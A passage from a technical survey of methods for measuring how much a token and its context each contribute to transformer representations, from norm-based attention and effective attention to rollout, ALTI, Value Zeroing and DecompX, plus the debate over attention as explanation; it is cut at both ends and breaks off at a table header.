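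They tested the measure on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They ranked tokens by their average contribution to later positions, set the transformed value vectors of the top or bottom tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded the change in perplexity (how badly a model predicts text). On a set of mathematics problems, removing the top tokens ranked by contribution weights did more damage than removing those ranked by any other measure, and removing the bottom tokens did less, at every removal rate in all four models. Attention weights did worst. Multiplying them by vector length helped, but adding direction brought the largest improvement. The results on ordinary web text were similar.

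Direction also explains more of the variation in contribution weights than length does. The table shows how much of the variance in LLaMA-3.1-8B's contribution weights different products of the factors explain.

| Factors | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Attention weight × length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention weight × direction | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Length × direction | 0.725 | 0.021 |

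The first token, which is the attention sink in these models, received 71% of the attention in LLaMA-3.1-8B but made up only 14% of the contribution. Its attention weight is almost no help in predicting its contribution. For later tokens, attention weight accounts for less than half of the variance in contribution.

The removal tests have two limits. Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens by the absolute size of the contribution, so the tests don't check whether its sign is right. They also protected the sinks from removal in the main tests. When they didn't, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. A large loss in a removal test counts as a sign that the removed tokens mattered, so by that standard the attention weights correctly identified tokens the models needed. Cunningham and Cirone instead see the collapse as a failure of attention weights, because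 sinks carry little meaning.

They conclude from their own experiments that the sink cancels the small, unwanted contributions that build up from many weak attention weights. The first token's value vector points slightly away from those of the other tokens (an average cosine of about −0.2), while the others point slightly towards one another (about 0.2). When they shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity rose steadily. Dropping the sinks from a heat map and rescaling the rest would hide this cancellation.

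For the split between word and context, ignoring direction usually understates the word, because the context's weight is spread over many vectors that only partly agree. Suppose that a token gives itself 0.10 and each of 18 others 0.05, that all the vectors have length 1, and that the cosine between any two of the 18 is 0.2. The context has 0.90 of the weight, but its vectors add up to a length of only

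$$0.05\sqrt{18 + 18\cdot 17\cdot 0.2} \approx 0.44.$$

Its share falls from 90% to about 82%. The effect can also reverse for a single word, as it does for "abdicated" in the example with SEP.

Contribution weights don't measure what a token contributes to the label. If the classifier in that example reads only the second component of the output, "abdicated" adds nothing to the score and SEP supplies all of it, although their contribution weights are 1.60 and −0.60. The method also hasn't been tested on BERT. Cunningham and Cirone used only models that read from left to right, and say the method should in principle apply to others.

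An earlier measure by Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, also takes direction into account. It scores a token by how close its vector is to the output of the whole attention block. It adds up absolute differences because a few components of BERT's vectors have extremely large values and dominate any sum of squares, including the one used to compute ordinary length. The measure sets the contribution of any vector too far from the output to zero, so it can't distinguish a token that adds nothing from one that opposes the rest.

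### Different weights with the same output

Cancellation can also be complete, so that a change in the weights has no effect. For example, if a head's value vectors are single numbers and three tokens have values 1, 2 and 3, the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of 2, and so do the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A heat map would highlight the outer tokens in the first case and the middle token in the second, but the head would pass the same output to the rest of the network.

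Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. They proved that this generally fails when the input has more tokens than the head's value vectors have components. BERT's value vectors have 64 components. With $n$ tokens, there are therefore at least $n - 64$ independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 uses up one of these. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough change also keeps them positive. An input of 128 tokens thus has at least 63 independent directions in which the weights could move unnoticed.

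Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, pointed out a gap in this argument. The alternative weights must be ones the head could produce from its queries and keys, which also have a limited number of components. This rules out many alternatives, so the weights are more identifiable than the proof suggests. But the researchers still found that long inputs tend to allow more than one set of weights.

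This matters less for named entity recognition than for tasks with longer texts. The CoNLL sentences that Kobayashi and colleagues sampled for their 2021 study averaged 21 tokens, and the Romanov sentence has ten. The problem would arise if a tagger read several sentences at once.

For longer inputs, Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which is what remains of the weights after one subtracts the part that has no effect. If $a$ is a row of weights, $V$ is the matrix of the head's value vectors, and $u_1, \ldots, u_k$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span all the changes with $u_m V = 0$, then

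$$a^{\perp} = a - \sum_{m=1}^{k} \langle a, u_m\rangle\, u_m.$$

In the example with values 1, 2 and 3, both sets of weights give the same effective attention of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These numbers don't sum to 1, and on real inputs some can be negative. The third token also gets the largest value, although its weight was no higher than the first token's in either set. Effective attention removes an ambiguity, but in an extreme case like this one it gives no information about where the head attended beyond what the head's output already shows.

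On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, Brunner and colleagues found that the peak of attention to SEP in BERT's middle layers disappeared when they used effective attention instead of raw attention. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared the two in BERT-base models fine-tuned for five language-understanding tasks, using an automatic classifier to sort attention maps by their visible patterns. With effective attention, vertical stripes, which mostly come from attention to CLS and SEP, were less common on every task. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, their share fell from 27.9% to 11.5%, while the share of blocks of attention within a sentence rose from 4.5% to 32.6%. In the final layer, SEP and punctuation lost weight on most tasks, and nouns, verbs and pronouns gained. Sun and Marasović therefore recommend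 effective attention.

The result on one of the five tasks, classifying film-review sentences, is puzzling. The sentences average about 25 tokens, and effective and ordinary attention should be identical at that length, yet the share of diagonal patterns rose from 6.1% to 11.5%. Padding short inputs with empty tokens might explain the rise. If so, padding could also explain some of the difference on the other tasks.

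Sun and Marasović also found that CLS kept its weight under effective attention, whereas it contributed little under the norm-based measure in the 2020 study by Kobayashi and colleagues. Effective attention removes weight only where its effects cancel exactly, while the norm-based measure scales each contribution by the length of the token's vector. A token with a short vector can therefore keep its effective attention and still add very little.

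### The residual connection

The measures above concern only what attention adds. The residual connection, which bypasses attention, matters more for the split between word and context. In their 2021 study, Kobayashi and colleagues compared the two routes with what they call the context-mixing ratio. They divide the output into a part from the other positions and a part from the position itself, which includes the residual vector:

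$$C_i = \sum_{j\neq i} g\Big(\sum_h a_{ij}^h f^h(x_j)\Big), \qquad P_i = g(x_i) + g\Big(\sum_h a_{ii}^h f^h(x_i)\Big),$$

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert C_i\rVert}{\lVert C_i\rVert + \lVert P_i\rVert}.$$

A ratio of 0.5 means that the other positions add a vector as long as the one preserved from the position itself. The table gives the average ratio over all tokens and layers, first from attention alone and then with the other parts of the block included.

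| What the ratio includes | BERT-base, CoNLL | BERT-base, Wikipedia | BERT-large, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 91.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| Weighted vectors | 79.0% | 85.2% | 87.0% |
| Attention weights, with half the credit given to the residual | 45.8% | 48.6% | 48.7% |
| Weighted vectors and residual | 22.4% | 22.3% | 19.1% |
| Weighted vectors, residual and layer normalization | 18.6% | 18.8% | 14.9% |

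The 91.7% is close to the figure for uniform attention, under which a token in a 21-token sentence would put about 95% of its weight on the other tokens. A common shortcut gives the residual half the credit, but this only halves the 91.7% and doesn't measure the residual's contribution. With everything included, the other positions account for less than a fifth. On CoNLL, the highest ratio for any token in any layer was 45.8%, so the position's own vector always outweighed the other positions.

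Kobayashi and colleagues traced the low ratio to several causes. The value and output matrices in the larger BERT models tend to shrink the vectors that pass through them, and the heads put much of their weight on tokens whose vectors are short. Layer normalization then shrinks attention's contribution slightly more than it shrinks the residual. The smallest model they tried, with two layers, had a ratio of 37%.

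These figures may resolve the conflict in Agarwal and colleagues' account of BERT, because the word could dominate the output vector through the residual connection while the attention weights looked balanced. Kobayashi and colleagues also found some support for Agarwal and colleagues' idea that hiding the word lets the context contribute more. In BERT-base's middle and deep layers, the ratio was 19% to 30% for masked tokens, compared with 15% to 20% overall. But BERT learns in training to fill in its own mask token from context, so a placeholder it has never learned to fill in might behave differently. The BERT models in the study were also general-purpose, not fine-tuned to tag names.

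Rare words took in less from other positions than common words did. The correlation between frequency rank and the ratio was −0.41 for BERT-base on CoNLL and −0.71 for BERT-large on Wikipedia, although smaller models didn't show this pattern. The average ratio may therefore overstate how much context each layer mixes into the representation of an unusual surname.

The ratio has its own problems as a split between word and context. It counts only a single token as the word, so at "Roman" it counts "##ov" as context, along with CLS and SEP. It also compares the lengths of the two parts without considering whether they point in the same direction. In their work on context mixing, Ferrando and colleagues point out that the vectors of randomly chosen tokens in models like BERT tend to point in almost the same direction. Much of the residual vector's length may therefore be common to every token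 and carry no information about "Romanov". If so, the ratio exaggerates how much information about the word the residual passes to the rest of the network.

### After the attention block

The feed-forward network, which comes next, can't bring in anything from other tokens, but it can strengthen or weaken what the vector already holds from each of them. Because its activation function is not linear, its output can't simply be split term by term. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) divides the output with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the effect of each input as all the inputs grow from zero to their actual values.

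In both BERT-base and GPT-2, the feed-forward network noticeably changed which tokens contributed most. It often amplified links between pieces of the same word and between the words of a fixed phrase. For "Romanov", this would strengthen the link between "Roman" and "##ov", so leaving out the feed-forward network could slightly understate the word's contribution. But the residual connection around the network and the layer normalization after it cancelled most of the change. In most layers, the residual connection carried a vector more than twice as long as the network's output, and layer normalization shrank the few components that held most of the change. The cancellation was weaker in layers 10 and 11 of BERT-base, close to where a tagger would predict its label.

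*GlobEnc* (2022), which presents a method for analysing the whole layer, reports that the two normalizations in a BERT layer counteract each other, so an analysis has to include both. The drop from 22.4% to 18.6% on CoNLL comes from the first normalization alone and may therefore partly reverse by the end of the layer. The ratio would still be far below the 91.7% estimated from the attention weights.

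Leaving out the residual connection clearly understates the word in the first layer, where the vector at "Roman" holds nothing from other tokens yet. In later layers, this omission can also understate the context. By layer 12, the vector that the residual connection carries forward may already contain information that attention added from "abdicated" in layer 3, but the mixing ratio counts the whole vector as the position's own.

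## How layers blur the link between a position and its word

From the second layer on, context mixing also makes it less clear which word an attention weight refers to. Suppose "throne" takes in some information from "Romanov" in layer 1. A head in layer 2 that attends from "Roman" to "throne" then retrieves a vector that partly came from the name, but the whole weight appears as context in a heat map. The opposite error happens when "Roman" attends to its own position after taking in information from "abdicated", because the whole weight then appears as the word's own contribution.

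Even a perfect analysis of one layer therefore gives only the contribution of each position. To find the contribution of each input word, one has to trace these contributions back through all the earlier layers.

### How much of a vector comes from its own token

In the same study that questioned whether attention weights are unique, Brunner and colleagues measured this blending with a method called Hidden Token Attribution. It measures how much the vector at a position changes when an input vector changes slightly. If $e_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ and $x_j$ is the input vector of token $j$, the contribution of token $j$ is

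$$c_{ij}^{\ell} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_i^{\ell} / \partial x_j \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_i^{\ell} / \partial x_k \rVert}.$$

The contributions to each position sum to 1, and $c_{ii}^{\ell}$ is the share of the position's own token.

They applied this to BERT-base, without fine-tuning, on 408 sentence pairs from a paraphrase dataset (21,723 tokens). The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. Even 10.7% is well above the 1.7% that each token would contribute if shares were equal, given an average of 58 tokens per input. In the first three layers, the position's own token was always the largest contributor. By the last two layers, some other token contributed more at 30% of positions. Nouns, verbs and adjectives kept more of their own input than determiners and prepositions, so names probably keep more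 than the average token.

The choice of data may have lowered these shares, because the two sentences of a paraphrase pair often repeat the same words. In one example, the verb "fit" drew on the same word in the other sentence, which counts as context. The shares were slightly larger on a dataset of single sentences averaging 11 tokens, closer to the length of the Romanov sentence.

Even when a word's share of its final vector is only 10.7%, the word can usually be identified from that vector. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the final vectors back to the input vectors, then looked for the closest input token in the same text. They found the right one 93% of the time. A word's share of the vector is therefore a poor guide to how much a classifier could learn about the word from that vector.

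These results seem to conflict with Kobayashi and colleagues' mixing ratio, which gave other positions less than a fifth of each layer's output. The difference arises partly because mixing accumulates over layers. If every layer kept 80% of a position's vector and took 20% from elsewhere, only $0.8^{12} \approx 7\%$ of the final vector would have stayed at that position throughout. But accumulation can't explain the 30.6% after a single layer. That difference probably arises because the mixing ratio adds the vectors from other positions before taking the length, so they can partly cancel, while Hidden Token Attribution adds the size of each token's effect separately, so 57 small effects can make a large total.

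### Attention and input contribution come apart

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, applied the same method to individual heads of BERT-base. They used 1,800 sentence pairs of at most 64 tokens from MNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. For each head, they compared the attention weights with how much each vector entering the layer contributed to the head's output, and with how much each original input token contributed.

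The weights matched the contributions from the layer's own inputs well. The average correlation was above 0.85 in 90% of heads and below 0.7 in only two. The weights matched the contributions from the original tokens much less well. After four layers, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers, the median was below 0.25. So a heat map of a late layer accurately shows which positions a head reads from, but is a poor guide to which words that information came from.

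Heads in BERT's early layers attend mostly to earlier tokens, and heads in later layers attend mostly to later ones. But those later positions have already taken in information from earlier words, and the contributions from the input are spread far more evenly in both directions. Heat maps of the later layers can therefore mislead a reader into concluding that the model is using the rest of the sentence.

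Pascual and colleagues also suggest that SEP stores general context, which heads retrieve by attending to it. Clark and colleagues saw little sign of this, and Kobayashi and colleagues found that SEP adds only a short vector. In this method, a head's contributions always sum to 1, even if the head adds almost nothing. A head could therefore appear to collect the whole sentence through SEP while hardly changing the vector at "Roman".

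### Attention rollout

The simplest way to trace attention back to the input is to multiply the weights of successive layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, called this attention rollout. It needs only the attention weights. They average the heads in each layer to get one matrix $\bar A^{(\ell)}$, then give half the credit to the residual connection by mixing in the identity matrix $I$, which sends each position entirely to itself:

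$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \hat A^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}.$$

Row $i$ of $R$ gives each input token's share of the final vector at position $i$, and the shares in each row sum to 1. The matrix product multiplies the weights along each path from the input to that position and adds up the results over all paths.

Two layers and two tokens are enough to show how this blurring happens. We treat "Romanov" and "abdicated" as one token each, leave out the special tokens, and assume the following averaged attention weights.

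| Attention | To "Romanov" | To "abdicated" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, from "Romanov" | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Layer 1, from "abdicated" | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Layer 2, from "Romanov" | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Layer 2, from "abdicated" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Halving these weights and adding 0.5 wherever a position attends to itself gives the two matrices to multiply, with layer 2 on the left:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.60 & 0.40 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.20 \\ 0.35 & 0.65 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.62 & 0.38 \\ 0.46 & 0.54 \end{pmatrix}.$$

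The top row is for "Romanov". Its word share is 0.62, of which $0.60 \times 0.80 = 0.48$ stayed at its own position and $0.40 \times 0.35 = 0.14$ went through "abdicated" and came back. The context share is 0.38. A heat map of layer 2 alone would show 0.20 for the word and 0.80 for the context.

For a split name, one would add up the entries for "Roman" and "##ov" in the row for "Roman", the token the classifier uses, and report CLS and SEP separately. Rollout therefore produces the two numbers that Agarwal and colleagues were looking for, but these numbers depend on the assumption that the residual connection gets exactly half the credit. If it gets 80%, which is closer to what Kobayashi and colleagues measured, the word share in this example rises from 0.62 to 0.80 with no change in the attention weights.

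Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer with six layers and eight heads per layer, trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they compared each token's score with the effect of replacing that token with an "unknown" token, and with the gradient of the output. The table gives the average rank correlations, with their second method, attention flow, in the last column.

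| Compared with | Attention, first layer | Attention, last layer | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing the token | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradient | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Rollout predicts the effect of replacing a token far better than the last layer's attention does, but barely better than the first layer's attention, where positions still correspond to words. On a DistilBERT model that classifies the sentiment of film-review sentences, no method's correlation with the gradient exceeded 0.14.

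Averaging the heads in every layer isn't necessary. Abnar and Zuidema also describe a version that keeps one head separate in the layer of interest and pools the heads in the layers below. This shows what that head collects from the input, but it still weights all heads equally in those lower layers.

### What depth does to rollout

Multiplying many such matrices makes the rows of the product more alike. In the example, the two rows differ by 0.45 in the share they give "Romanov" after one layer, and by only 0.16 after two. If ten more layers each reduced the gap to 0.4 of its previous size, it would be about 0.00002. Rollout would then give "Romanov" practically the same share in its own final vector as in the vector for "abdicated", so the "word share" would hardly depend on which word the model was labelling.

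Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, analyse this effect with a standard result about such matrices. Let $\kappa$ be half the largest total difference between any two rows of $R$, let $d$ be the number of tokens, and let $v$ be the average row. Then every row satisfies

$$\sum_j |R_{ij} - v_j| \le 2\,\frac{d-1}{d}\,\kappa.$$

Every position therefore has nearly the same profile when $\kappa$ is small. In transformers they trained to predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, the rows did grow more alike with depth. The theory doesn't guarantee this convergence for every model, and a strong residual connection slows it. They treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads and warn against using it as a faithful attribution.

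### Attention flow

Attention flow starts from the same averaged weights, with half assigned to the residual connection, but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. It then computes the most that could flow between each input token and the final position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe share its capacity.

In the two-token example, the direct path from "Romanov" to itself carries 0.60 and the path through "abdicated" carries 0.35, for a total flow of 0.95. The flow from "abdicated" is $0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60$. The two flows sum to 1.55 because the method computes each one as if the other took up no capacity in the pipes. Dividing each by 1.55 gives 0.61 and 0.39, almost the same as rollout here, but this extra step has no clear justification.

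Flow is also slow. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout. *AtMan* (2023), which presents a competing method, dismisses flow as too computationally demanding to evaluate on large language models.

### Better measurements within each layer

Rollout can multiply any matrices of contributions, so it doesn't have to start from attention weights. *GlobEnc*, ALTI and Value Zeroing each measure contributions within a layer in a different way, then use rollout to combine the layers.

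*GlobEnc* starts from Kobayashi and colleagues' vector lengths, which already combine the heads. It also includes the measured residual and both layer normalizations, but omits the direct effect of the feed-forward network. The table shows how the choice of components changed the rank correlation with a gradient-based score after rollout. The model was BERT-base, fine-tuned on film-review sentences (SST-2), sentence pairs (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain).

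| What rollout multiplies | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, half the credit to the residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths and residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Vector lengths, residual and first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Vector lengths, residual and both normalizations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

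The standard version of rollout, in the first row, did no better than chance on two of the datasets. The fourth row is more worrying for attempts to get closer to the right answer by adding components one at a time, because including only the first normalization, without the second that counteracts it, reversed the sign of the correlation on two datasets.

Agreement with gradients is also a weak standard, since gradients have faults of their own. ALTI did better on a more direct test. It is the full method behind the distance-based measure that Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2022, and its name stands for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. Like *GlobEnc*, it combines the heads' vectors first. If $T_{ij}$ is the resulting vector for token $j$ and $y_i$ is the attention block's output, the token's score is

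$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij}\rVert_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ik}\rVert_1)},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The scores for each position sum to 1, and rollout turns them into shares for the input tokens.

Ferrando and colleagues removed the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured the drop in BERT's confidence. A larger drop means a better ranking. The table includes integrated gradients, which did best on average among the gradient methods they tried.

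| Dataset | Rollout | GlobEnc | Integrated gradients | ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.074 | 0.174 | 0.223 | 0.317 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.090 | 0.207 | 0.214 | 0.308 |
| Singular or plural verb | 0.108 | 0.251 | 0.315 | 0.372 |

On IMDB, replacing the sum of absolute differences with ordinary (Euclidean) distance lowered ALTI's score from 0.308 to 0.286 for BERT, and from 0.266 to 0.203 for RoBERTa, a related model. Ferrando and colleagues also compared explanations across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights, and ALTI's explanations varied less than those of the gradient methods. But ALTI ignores the classifier, so it gives the same shares for every label.

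Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), sets one token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer, keeps the attention weights unchanged, and recomputes the layer's output. The token's score at each position is the cosine distance between the original and new outputs there. Because the whole layer is recomputed, the score includes the effect of the feed-forward network and doesn't require a separate rule for combining the heads.

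The test used sentences in which one word determines the right form of another, such as "The pictures of some hat [MASK] scaring Marcus", where "pictures" makes "were" correct instead of "is". After rollout, Value Zeroing had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the effect of blanking out each token in fine-tuned BERT, compared with 0.19 for ALTI and −0.09 for GlobEnc. This was the highest correlation among the methods tested, but it is still low. Changing the distance measure had little effect on how well Value Zeroing identified the decisive words within each layer.

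Value Zeroing has a drawback when used to separate word from context. Zeroing the value vector at "Roman" removes what "Roman" passes to itself through attention, but not what the residual connection carries. In the first layer, the residual vector contains only the token itself, so the score leaves out the main route by which the word reaches the next layer. The method leaves the residual connection alone because it is designed to measure mixing between positions, which it does well, but a measure of the word's share would also have to include the residual.

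### Keeping the vectors apart

All these methods reduce each contribution to a single number before combining layers, which can assign credit to the wrong word. Suppose that after layer 1, the vector at "throne" is the sum of $(1, 0)$ from "Romanov" and $(0, 1)$ from "throne" itself. A head in layer 2 attends to "throne", but its matrices pass on only the first component, so everything the head retrieves comes from "Romanov". Rollout can't detect this because it uses only each word's share of the vector, which is half.

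Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping a separate vector for each input token at every position. If $x_{j\leftarrow k}$ is the part of position $j$'s vector that came from token $k$, then attention passes on

$$z_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_h\sum_j a_{ij}^h\, x_{j\leftarrow k}\, W_V^h W_O^h.$$

Each head uses its own weights and matrices, so the heads are not averaged. The parts then go through the residual connections, layer normalizations and feed-forward networks, and finally through the classifier, which gives a positive or negative score for each token and each label. For a tagger, one could add up the scores for "Roman" and "##ov" to get the word's contribution to PER, and do the same for the context. Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX beat gradient methods, *GlobEnc* and ALTI on standard removal tests.

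The parts always add up to the vector that the model computed, but they aren't the only correct division, because the output of the feed-forward network's curved activation function can be divided in more than one way. DecompX replaces the curve with a straight line from zero to the point on the curve for the given input. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) uses the tangent at that point and puts the remainder into a separate term that belongs to no token.

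The two rules can give contributions with opposite signs. BERT's activation function, GELU, turns an input of −1 into about −0.16. If the context supplied the whole −1, the line from zero would assign it −0.16. The tangent at −1 slopes slightly downward, so it would assign the context +0.08 and put −0.24 in the leftover term, for the same total. The rules agree for ReLU, a simpler function made of two straight lines. The two methods also treat the network's constant vectors differently. DecompX divides them among the tokens, generally giving larger shares to tokens with long vectors in a similar direction, while Oh and Schuler keep them in the leftover term.

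Oh and Schuler's results also show the effect of mixing across layers. They scored each earlier token by subtracting its contribution from the output and measuring how much the log probability of the next token fell. In a 125-million-parameter language model, this score correlated only weakly with the average attention weights, and the correlation was highest in the first layer.

### Language models that read from left to right

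Rollout has another problem in GPT-style models. The first token can attend only to itself, so any credit that reaches it stays there. Suppose that every later position gives the first token 60% of its attention, a realistic amount for an attention sink. With half the credit going to the residual connection, each layer moves 30% of the credit still held by other tokens to the first token. After 32 layers, all other tokens together would have $0.7^{32}$ of the credit, or about 0.001%. Abnar and Zuidema anticipated a milder form of this bias and advised correcting for the number of tokens that each position can attend to, but that correction doesn't remove sinks.

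*AtMan* tests rollout on a generative model. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, rollout scored 23.1 for average precision in finding the relevant text, compared with 73.7 for the method *AtMan* proposes. The comparison comes from a rival method's developers, who had to adapt rollout to generated text, but the gap is large.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, adapted ALTI to such models. Their method, ALTI-Logit, calculates how much each position's vector adds to the predicted token's score in each layer, then uses ALTI to trace that amount back to the input. In their example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the score. The word "upon" supplies half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its contribution to the score is $10 \times 0.5 + 4 \times 0.25 = 6$.

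On models including the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, this method agreed better with the words that grammar requires than gradients or removal did. Tracing back through the layers helped most when those words were far from the prediction. At shorter distances, assuming that each position still represented its own token worked about as well as tracing the mixing. Agreement with grammar measures only plausibility, and the method doesn't divide the feed-forward networks' direct effects on the score among the tokens.

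The original form of rollout is still used. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to an image classifier, again averaging the heads and giving the residual half the credit. Tang and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to large language models, recursively tracing conversations through links between turns instead of layers.

### How far to trust the shares

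Most of these methods can give a share to the word and the remainder to the context, but the tests support the rankings better than the shares. Removing the top tokens and computing a rank correlation both depend only on the tokens' order. Suppose one method gives "Romanov" 0.40 and six other tokens 0.10 each, while a second gives it 0.88 and the others 0.02 each. Both rank the name first and would do equally well on these tests, but the context share is 0.60 by the first method and 0.12 by the second. The tests also didn't involve tagging names.

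Rollout, *GlobEnc*, ALTI, Value Zeroing and DecompX also take the attention weights as given. They trace what each word supplies to the vectors that attention mixes, but not how words affect the weights. If "abdicated" matters mainly because it changes where "Roman" attends, these methods credit the tokens that "Roman" attends to. Hidden Token Attribution includes this effect because its gradients also pass through the queries and keys, but it measures only the response to very small changes in the input.

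## The dispute over attention as explanation

All the methods described so far start from the attention weights and then correct for factors such as the number of heads, the lengths of the vectors or the mixing between layers. Some researchers doubt that the weights are a useful starting point. The dispute began in 2019 over models simpler than BERT, in which a single attention layer gives each word one weight. It involves three separate claims.

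Attention weights could describe *routing*, or how strongly a head draws on each position. They could also give a *ranking* of words by how much the prediction depends on them. Or they could divide *credit*, so that a word with 60% of the weight supplied 60% of the reason for the label. Calculating how much a word and its context each contributed to a label requires the credit interpretation, but most of the experiments tested the ranking interpretation.

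### Disagreement with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models that read a text with two LSTMs, one in each direction, to produce a hidden state for every word. One attention layer averages the hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks were question answering, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and seven kinds of two-way text classification.

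Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, they should agree with other measures of importance. One measure they used was the gradient of the output with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was leave-one-out, the change in the output when one word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

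The table gives the average tau between attention weights and each measure. The last column is for a simpler model with no LSTM, where each word's vector reaches the attention layer without information from other words. The classification figures are for one of the two classes, and those for the other differ by less than 0.1.

| Dataset | Gradient, with LSTM | Leave-one-out, with LSTM | Gradient, no LSTM |
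|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Agreement is weak with the LSTM and much stronger without it. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM weakens agreement because each hidden state may hold information from the whole text, while a heat map assigns that state's weight to a single word. Context mixing causes the same problem in the upper layers of a transformer.

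Kendall's tau also counts the order of words that hardly matter, so noise among them could lower it. Jain and Wallace concede this but point out that the same noise should lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was still higher than attention's agreement with either, by more than 0.2 on average. A more serious objection is that the other measures aren't a gold standard. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 survey of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, describes a 2021 study in which Neely and colleagues compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients and three other methods. The methods agreed only slightly, and Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods should not be used to test any of them.

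### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also expected very different weights to produce a different prediction. They first randomly shuffled each text's weights 100 times, leaving the hidden states unchanged. For one negative film review, where the original weights highlight "waste", the median change in the output was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Next, they searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. In simplified form, they looked for new weights $\tilde\alpha$ that solve

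$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha) - \hat y(\alpha)| \le 0.01.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put weight on no words in common. The search often got close to 0.69. In the film review, it moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed essentially the same. Diabetes was an exception. When a record showed that the patient had the disease, a few words nearly determined the prediction, and moving attention away from them changed it.

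Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected this second experiment. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights should be expected to give the same output. (The later proof that attention weights are often not identifiable uses similar arithmetic.) More importantly, no model had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that learned to compute them.

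Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete second models to imitate the first model's predictions while attending elsewhere. If $b$ is the original model and $a$ the new one, the training loss for each text was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where TVD measures the difference between the predictions, KL measures the difference between the weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. The table compares F1 scores for the original model, a model with all weights fixed to be equal, and the trained alternative. The last column gives the JSD between the original weights and the alternative ones.

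| Dataset | Original | Equal weights | Trained alternative | Distance between weights |
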